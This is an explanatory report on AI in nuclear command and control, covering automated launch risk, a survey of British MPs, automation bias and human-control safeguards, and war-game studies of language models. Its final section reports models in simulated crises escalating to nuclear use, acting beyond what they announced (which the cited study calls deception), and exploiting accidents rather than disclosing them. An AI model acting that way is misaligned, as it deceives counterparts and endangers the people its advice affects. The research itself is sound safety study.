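### The chance of a mistake over decades

A machine that sometimes fired by mistake might still frighten an enemy, but a state should not want one. The case for having such a machine therefore depends on the premise that it will not fire by mistake.

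Lowther and McGiffin propose that several algorithms of different designs assess the data, and that a person step in whenever the algorithms disagree. This would catch some errors, but not those the algorithms share because they use the same sensors or training data. Lowther and McGiffin also cite about three dozen accidents with American nuclear weapons since 1950, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This record is good evidence that the safety devices inside the weapons work, but it provides little evidence about the risk that a system would fire them on purpose because it had misread an attack.

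Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argue in War on the Rocks that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that led Stanislav Petrov to reject a Soviet warning in 1983. A program's results can also reflect its owners' fears. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression, and its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983.

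Even a small risk adds up. Suppose an automated system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.999, and the chance of getting through 30 years is 0.999 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.97. The chance of at least one false launch is then:

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

If two states each had such a system, the chance would be about 6%. The rate is illustrative. It would take about 3,000 years of operation without a false launch to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher.

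Whether a 3% risk is worth taking depends on how much the machine would reduce the chance of a deliberate attack. If that chance was 2% over those 30 years without the machine, even perfect deterrence would leave the country worse off. If it was 10% and the machine halved it, the country would be better off. But the extra deterrence is probably small for a state whose submarines already make retaliation likely.

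Leaving the system off in peacetime would reduce the risk. At the same error rate, switching it on for one week a year would cut the 30-year risk to about 0.06%. The true reduction would be smaller, because leaders would switch it on during crises, when military activity is unusual and an enemy might be attacking the communications network.

### An experiment with British politicians

An automated threat also has to convince the enemy. No state is known to have openly used one in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran a survey experiment. They questioned 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) that October.

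Members of the public and MPs read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people decide whether to fire, while in the other, AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated one, the system is on. Each member of the public read one version, while MPs read both in random order.

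The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the human-controlled one.

| Question | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to fire if NATO crosses the line? | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Should Britain help cross the line? | Strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | No clear difference | Support fell by about 9 percentage points |
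| How likely is Russia to fire by mistake? | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

These figures are in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 62.3%, for example, is 12.3 points but a relative increase of almost 25%. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz report a rise of "over 13" points in the public's belief that Russia would fire. They mention over 1,000 citizens, so the figure may come from the second sample.

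The result for MPs is the most relevant to policy but the most puzzling. They were less willing to cross the line even though they thought Russia was no more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs were less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with. Or the MPs may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down from an unprecedented threat.

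The effect on MPs was also small. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is 10 or 11 people, and the difference on the original seven-point scale was only 0.18 points. The 2025 version of the study also compared both threats with a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit threat under human control raised MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points, about twice the effect of automating the threat.

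In the scenario, respondents' own intelligence agencies told them the system was real, so the threatening state did not have to convince them, which is the hardest part of making such a threat. MPs also answered in safety, without allies, advisers or a war in progress, and most are not nuclear specialists. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that automation can make some people more cautious when they believe the system is real. It does not show that a government would give in, or that automation would deter a nuclear attack on the state that owns it.

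### Coercion and bluffing

The Estonian scenario also shows that automation could help an aggressor. Perimeter was built for retaliation, but the imagined Russian system protects an invasion. Coercion means using threats to stop others from acting or to make them give something up. Nuclear coercion is usually hard because carrying out the threat could bring ruinous retaliation. That risk does not deter a computer unless someone programs it to take the risk into account, so automating the decision may make an otherwise irrational threat more believable.

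Such a system would be far more accident-prone than Perimeter because it would fire on detecting conventional missiles or aircraft, which are common near a war zone and easy to misidentify. A NATO training flight or a decoy could set it off, even if NATO had decided to heed the threat.

Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that most leaders would take this step, given the dangers, but think it would tempt a leader who is losing a conventional war or fears a sudden strike on the leadership. Others could claim to have taken it. If the claim alone makes an enemy more cautious, a bluffing state can gain some of the advantage without the risk of an accidental launch.

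Other governments would find it very hard to expose the bluff. A state would not show them its source code, because they might find a weakness in it. They could look for evidence from spies and intercepted messages, and a leader caught lying would be less believable next time. But even a government that thought the claim only 20% likely to be true might hesitate.

Bluffing can also make honest threats less effective. If governments come to expect bluffs, a state with a real system has to do more to prove that the system exists, perhaps by testing it publicly or giving up the ability to switch it off. An opponent that dismissed a real system as a bluff could trigger a launch that neither side wanted.

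Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike, which would reduce the fear that led to Perimeter. This would do less to stop a state that wanted automation for conquest. They also want NATO to use war games to practise responding to an automated threat, including when NATO cannot establish from intelligence whether the automated system exists.

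## What human control requires when a machine advises

A state that rejects automated launch must still settle how much a machine may influence the people who decide whether to launch. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but a person can make the final decision without adding anything to the software's analysis.

### In the loop, on the loop and in control

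When the person does nothing, perhaps because they are confused or a communication line has failed, a system with a human in the loop stays idle, but one with a human on the loop acts. People don't always use the labels this way. A crew that can only override the machine is on the loop, but Raytheon, which makes the Patriot air-defence missile, has described it as having "automated operations" with a "man-in-the-loop" override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

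Both labels describe the person's position, and a person in either position may have no idea what the system is doing. In the debate on autonomous weapons, critics therefore began asking for "meaningful human control", a phrase that remains vague and contested in law, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to make it precise enough for engineers to design for. They started from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, and extended it to actions that people carry out through machines. They set two conditions:

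- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system did back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, with a proper moral understanding of it.

They call both conditions necessary, which leaves open whether a system that meets them is fully under control.

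Warning software would fail the tracking condition if it classified a research rocket as an attack because it could not take account of a launch notice. It would also fail if its designers had tuned it never to miss a missile, while the country's leaders cared more about avoiding false alarms. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians that discusses the same conditions, adds that someone has to decide whose moral reasons the system should follow.

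Tracing can fail when knowledge of the system is split between groups and nobody understands enough to answer for the outcome. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

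### Approval without a check

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why a person in the loop may not be in control. The person may influence only a minor part of the process, or may lack the information to do anything except approve. Even someone who contributes meaningfully may not know what the system can and cannot do. Their example, taken from earlier writers on autonomous weapons, is a person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

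Hospital staff have ended up in roughly that position. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a radiation therapy machine that often stopped with a poorly explained error message until the operator pressed P to proceed. The errors rarely meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. When it did malfunction, they pressed P again, and one operator unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

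The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns of a similar drift in nuclear command. People who defer too much to a system can go from making the final decision to watching the software make it, even though the written procedure would still show a human in the loop.

### What experiments show

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some identifying features hidden.

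In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right or wrong. Some rounds had no advice, for comparison.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified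 none.

These rates show how often people changed their minds, which is not the same as automation bias, because some of the advice was right. Participants also correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than tossing a coin, so taking advice was often sensible. The evidence about people who know AI well is thin, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

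Soldiers might behave differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table mainly covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's advice.

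| | Young public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the young public to follow wrong advice. They also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young public made almost no distinction. Military training may explain these differences, but the study cannot prove it because the cadets also knew more about AI and answered three years after the public did.

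The last row probably exaggerates how widespread distrust of algorithms is. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and an algorithm in 44% of those rounds, would give about 519 rounds with an algorithm, and the study's total is 516. The researchers therefore seem to have counted nearly all of them. If so, many of the supposed rejections came from cadets who were right from the start and kept an answer that the algorithm shared.

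Experience does not remove the problem. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written by researchers who have studied safety-critical work since 2020, reports that bad AI predictions make human experts perform worse. It also cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Coding tools have improved much since then, so the slowdown may have disappeared. For a command post, the developers' mistaken belief matters more than the slowdown, because it means a staff's confidence in its software is weak evidence that the software helps.

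### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy fighter, killing three people. The two shootdowns were among only 11 Patriot launches, according to Breaking Defense. The Patriot's radar detects and identifies an aircraft, and a computer uses the data to manage the launch. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The Army's established practice also favoured the automated settings.

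John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot missile system, concluded that an inadequately trained crew turns it into "a de facto fully automated system". The crews could override the system, but that is of little use if they can't tell when they should.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's Patriot missile system with Aegis, the Navy's combat system for warships. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their choices about training, doctrine and procedure can build in automation bias. Better choices can reduce the bias, but mishaps remain possible.

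In 1988, the USS Vincennes, a ship equipped with the Aegis combat system, mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favor of their own wrong judgment. They cover the incident in one sentence and don't discuss how clearly the ship's displays presented the information. If they are right, deferring to the machine would have saved the airliner.

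A general instruction to trust machines less would therefore have helped in Iraq but done harm in the Persian Gulf. Both crews needed a way to tell, in the time they had, whether the machine was right.

### Five conditions for a real check

Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One way to start is to ask five questions about each person whose approval is supposed to protect against the machine's mistakes:

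1. Does the person have information that does not come from the machine?
2. Is there time to compare that information with the machine's advice?
3. Is the person competent to judge, which includes knowing how the machine tends to fail?
4. Does the person have the authority to refuse, so that a refusal stops the process?
5. Can the person refuse without risking punishment, even if the machine later proves right?

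Human approval of a machine's advice is close to a formality if the person lacks any one of expertise, time, authority or independent access to the evidence. For example, an expert with an hour to spare and full authority still cannot check a radar track that is available only to the software.

Suppose an officer has four minutes to confirm an AI warning of a missile attack. If the screen shows only the software's merged picture, the officer can't check the warning and can only repeat what the software concluded. A separate radar feed would provide independent evidence, but the radar may not detect the missile until three of the four minutes have passed. The officer would then have only one minute to use that evidence, so an assessment of human control should count that minute rather than all four.

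Competence is hard to acquire because no officer has seen a real nuclear attack. Military commands could plant false warnings in exercises, including some that only a second sensor would expose, and measure how many the officer catches. Authority depends on whether the procedure lets the officer reject a warning, as Petrov did when he reported the Soviet warning of 1983 as false. An officer whose only choice is when to press "confirm" lacks that authority.

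Blame makes the fifth question difficult. An officer who rejects a true warning may have helped lose a war, whereas one who confirms a false warning can blame the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. A careful design could use this tendency by sending a warning forward only when the officer confirms it, so that a hesitant officer who does nothing stops a false alarm. If the warning instead goes forward unless the officer objects, the same hesitation lets the false alarm through.

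This officer could pass the test in a 30-minute attack if the command keeps a separate sensor feed and protects people who say no. In an attack from a submarine close to the coast, the officer would probably fail simply because there would be too little time.

A planner who chooses among options that an LLM drafted six hours earlier is in a better position, with time to read the sources and call colleagues. The likely weakness is missing information. The planner can test each option on the list but may not notice one that the model left out, such as waiting or phoning the other government. If the model tends to recommend escalation, a possibility researchers study in simulated crises, the whole list may be skewed that way. The planner can guard against this by writing down a few options before reading the model's draft.

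The planner's other sources may also include LLM output. Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that informs nuclear options. Without that rule, a planner might unknowingly check a model's draft against an intelligence summary written by the same model.

The penalty for refusing is milder here, but a commander who wants options in a couple of minutes may see a planner who rejects the draft as slow. Even so, a planner with good working habits can meet all five conditions, as long as nobody later reuses the list in a faster crisis as if the earlier approval still applied.

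### When the machine is better than the person

People also make terrible mistakes, and a machine that makes fewer seems to deserve more trust. Shanahan accepts that AI will match or exceed human performance in more national-security work, but denies that this makes it the right answer everywhere. The case for deferring to a very accurate machine would be strong if every mistake were equally bad.

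Suppose, for illustration, that an officer stops 80% of false alarms but rejects 2% of real ones. The table shows the officer's effect on 10,000 alarms from machines of different quality.

| Share of the machine's alarms that are real | False alarms the officer stops | Real alarms the officer wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,920 | 2 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 80 | 198 |

With the best machine, the officer makes more mistakes than he corrects. But confirming a false alarm may start a nuclear war, while rejecting a real warning means replying after the first warheads land, with whatever forces survive. Even in the last row, the officer is worth having if a false launch is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a late reply (198 divided by 80).

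A state with submarines at sea should find that easy to accept, but one that could lose its whole arsenal in a first strike has a stronger reason to trust the machine. However, warning systems so far have been much closer to the first row than the last, so the argument for deference depends on a machine that nobody has yet shown to exist.

A more accurate machine can also make the person using it more prone to error. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of research on automation bias, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The officer's 80% rate might therefore fall as the alarms became more reliable. If it fell to 20%, a false launch would have to be about ten times as bad as a late reply to justify keeping the officer. Commands would need to measure this rate regularly by planting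 errors, rather than assume that a good officer stays alert.

### Safeguards inside a nuclear state

The clearest AI rule the United States has adopted is in Section 1638 of its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. This statement of policy says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute the president's decisions on nuclear use. The policy applies to carrying out a launch order, where two-person rules and electronic locks already exist, and does not require anyone to check the AI advice that led to the order.

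Some older safeguards not designed for AI also help. One is the two-sensor requirement for warnings, and another is the United States' Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people who work with nuclear weapons. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the vetting will have to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command. One of his reasons is that people have reportedly changed their behaviour after interacting with AI systems.

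Most other safeguards are still proposals. The memo on a risk-assessment framework proposes that STRATCOM, the NNSA and several Pentagon offices write one standard for judging AI in nuclear systems. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts and how it responds when attacked. They would also test it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Only that test would show whether the human check works. The memo also recommends that the Pentagon's chief AI office and its advanced research agency, DARPA, join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements for the arsenal.

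Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want states to agree on a numerical ceiling for the risk of an accidental launch. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop creates a false sense of security because it does not guarantee any particular level of risk. They draw on civil nuclear power, where by 1986 the US regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. They suggest keeping the probability of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year.

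Analysts would estimate the risk with an event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard and multiplies the chances of failure. For illustration, say that a model invents threat data once in ten years. Other systems miss the error 1% of the time, the officer then misses it 10% of the time, and leaders launch in 1% of the cases that remain:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one in a million per year, ten times the proposed ceiling. If the officer approves everything, the third number becomes 1 and the risk rises to one in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that each percentage already allows for the earlier failures. The officer may be especially likely to miss an error convincing enough to get past the other systems.

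Nobody could confirm such a low rate from experience, since that would take about 30 million years without an accident. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be useful because it would show how little the promise of human control guarantees. An event tree could show which safeguard contributes most, even if the total risk estimate is unreliable.

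The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how well a state protects its nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. AI may have undermined both assumptions, so the group wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that account for AI. Independent reviewers could follow an AI tool from conventional intelligence into nuclear warning, a path that may not be the responsibility of any single office.

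Testing should include rare events, because they caused the worst false alarms. Engineers could leave data from the Greenland moonrise and the Norwegian research rocket out of a model's training and then test how it classifies both events.

After a roundtable with more than 60 participants in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a list of policy options for discussion. One option would bar AI from some functions, starting with the authority to launch, and tightly limit its use in decision support. Agencies would first use AI for lower-risk work such as maintenance and logistics. They would require a new review, new tests and new policy approval before moving a tool to a more sensitive job, to keep a maintenance tool from gradually becoming an adviser.

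Another option is to avoid software that automatically shortens deliberation in a crisis. One panellist argued that delay can calm a confrontation, because diplomacy between people is slow and encourages restraint. A stricter rule could require staff to use any time that software saves to check a second source before they discuss strike options. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, by contrast, makes faster adoption a goal. A commander who adopts AI for speed would have to accept that staff in a warning centre should use some of the time saved to check the machine.

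## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

A planner who uses options drafted by an LLM needs to know whether the model tends to recommend escalation. Nobody can observe this in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers test models in war games, where each player makes decisions for a government in a fictional conflict.

### How the games work

The researchers first tell the model which country it leads or advises, what that country wants and what has happened so far. The model then picks from a menu of actions, which may range from a diplomatic visit to a nuclear strike. A program works out the consequences and describes the new situation, and the model picks again. Afterwards, the researchers score each action by how far it escalates the conflict. They repeat the simulation several times because a model can choose differently in the same situation.

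In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used this method with eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model in each game. Each nation chose from 27 actions over 14 turns, and a second model summarised the consequences. Some games started peacefully, while others started with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that the details of their prompts probably affected the results.

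The results also depend on the scoring scale, and any such scale contains a judgement about how much worse one action is than another. Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused the game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* and explain that peaceful actions scored as low as −2 and nuclear ones as high as 60. It would take 30 peace offers to offset one nuclear strike, so a few strikes can dominate an average.

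*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis. The game offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o nine, so the newer models were less like the experts.

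All three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless attacked, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI-enabled weapon do the targeting. The models were poor at imitating disagreement. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated advisers discussed the crisis in what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A commander who used these models to rehearse an argument among advisers would have heard little disagreement.

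### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer and more detailed nuclear game. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

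In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models read a description of each option but did not see its number on Payne's escalation scale.

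Payne also added accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear end of the menu, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that the change was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
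| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The wins exclude games that models played against themselves. The percentages include both sides of those games, so each model has 14 results and 7% means one case. Tactical use here means a nuclear strike on a military target, while strategic war means a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

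At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The 95% figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on his scale, but two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities. A model could make such a threat without having fired anything, and he reports that this happened three times.

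Strategic war occurred three times, always when GPT-5.2 played Gemini in a game with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario where each side believed the other was about to strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices. When a model de-escalated, it fought less intensely but did not offer the other side anything.

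Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the opponent retreat. The other side stepped down after 25% of actions at any nuclear level and after 18% of those at the level of tactical use or above. An appendix to the study gives the second figure as 14%, based on only 28 cases.

The models also handled accidents badly. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne had prompted them to consider it. Opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. Some models planned to exploit the confusion, and Gemini reasoned that an accident had helped it by making it look reckless. In a real crisis, an adviser that behaved this way would omit one of the most useful options, which is to phone the other side and explain the mistake.

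The models' announcements were poor predictors of their actions when the stakes were high. Claude did roughly what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear actions begin, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time overall, and at every level it sometimes went further. Payne calls this deception, and the models' written reasoning sometimes describes it as a deliberate strategy.

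### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline would win. Half of these 12 games ended in outright victory well before the deadline. Claude won 100% of its open-ended games against other models but only 33% of those with deadlines, while GPT-5.2 won 0% of its open-ended games and 75% of those with deadlines. When the two played each other, Claude won all three open-ended games and GPT-5.2 won all three with deadlines.

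Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents began to ignore it. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six open-ended results and in all eight results with a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to outright victory with two turns left and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

In another game, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini on turn 19 of 20. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into an all-out attack.

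Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. If raters prefer diplomatic answers, the model may learn to avoid escalation until the alternative is certain defeat. He acknowledges that he can't prove this from outside OpenAI.

The win rates are based on very few games. Claude's fell from 100% to 33%, or from six wins in six games to two in six. The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another, defeat meant the destruction of the government and the end of national independence. None of the open-ended games had stakes that extreme, so the wording could explain part of the apparent effect of the deadlines.

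Payne recognises this problem but thinks the deadline matters most, because GPT-5.2 changed in the same direction in all four deadline scenarios, including a race for mineral deposits in which national survival was not at stake. He also notes that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when nobody enforced the deadline. This supports his view, but he gives no figures for those rounds. A deadline effect is plausible, and it matters because a president may have only minutes to decide in a nuclear crisis, but 21 games are too few to show how large it is.

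### A game that rewards escalation

In Payne's game, whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap. A side that made a concession would therefore lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. A lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count toward the result.

Under another rule, threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne included this rule to distinguish talk from action, but it also let a model make its threats more effective by firing first.

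The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In the alliance scenario, the instructions said that backing down would make allies defect. In one of the power-transition games, a model explained its aggression by repeating the instruction that the opportunity might not come again. No model made a concession, but a human player who understood the rules might have refused to as well, so this is weaker evidence of a built-in reluctance to yield than it first appears.

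The differences between the models are harder to explain away, because all three played under the same rules. In games against itself, GPT-5.2 avoided nuclear use for 40 turns, while Claude used nuclear weapons by turn four and finished the game by turn seven. If Payne is right that models differ this much, replacing one model with another could change the advice a defence ministry's planners receive, even if the instructions stayed the same.

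### Threats and use in 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives up the realism of a long game to collect far more data. The benchmark comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military planning software for the US government. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and military officers reviewed some of them. Of the 151, 76 are about escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

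By changing the country and adding sentences, the researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They put each one to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five courses:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, another Chinese model, had the highest. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, which made up 8% to 22% of each model's answers. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

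Merging the two figures would make the models look much more likely to fire than they were. But a threat can still do harm, because it can provoke the other side, as it usually did in Payne's games, and a leader who makes one may feel obliged to carry it out. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests nuclear threats this readily could make them seem more normal.

The gap between less than 2% here and 95% in Payne's games is partly a matter of counting. His games had about 31 decisions each on average, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

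1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The length of the games could therefore explain much of the difference. The rest must come from other factors, such as Payne's broader definition of nuclear use, the rules, and an opponent that also escalated. A model that looks safe when it answers one question may be much less safe when it advises throughout a crisis.

The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear course of action in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asks once would have an 80% chance of missing a recommendation that appears in one run out of five. The planner could also see a rare answer and mistake it for the model's usual one.

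A model can be consistent and still unsafe. Gemini gave the steadiest answers and recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9%. Behaviour in a crisis also did not predict behaviour elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

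The choice of country had a larger effect than the added sentences. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since states have different nuclear policies and Pakistan threatens early use to deter a conventional attack. But a US command might also ask a model to predict what North Korea will do. If the 31% comes from how people write about North Korea, the model could lead planners to expect a nuclear threat that North Korea does not intend to make.

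To test the effect of framing, the researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

The fixed menu is the main weakness of this design. An adviser could normally suggest consulting allies or waiting for more information, but the menu offered neither. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and 14 of the 24 answers on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Most of the alternatives the models proposed across the benchmark were close to an option they had already chosen, and only one included anything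 nuclear. The menu therefore does not seem to have caused the nuclear threats, but it probably made the models look less willing to cooperate than they would be in a normal conversation.

### Simple ways to reduce escalation

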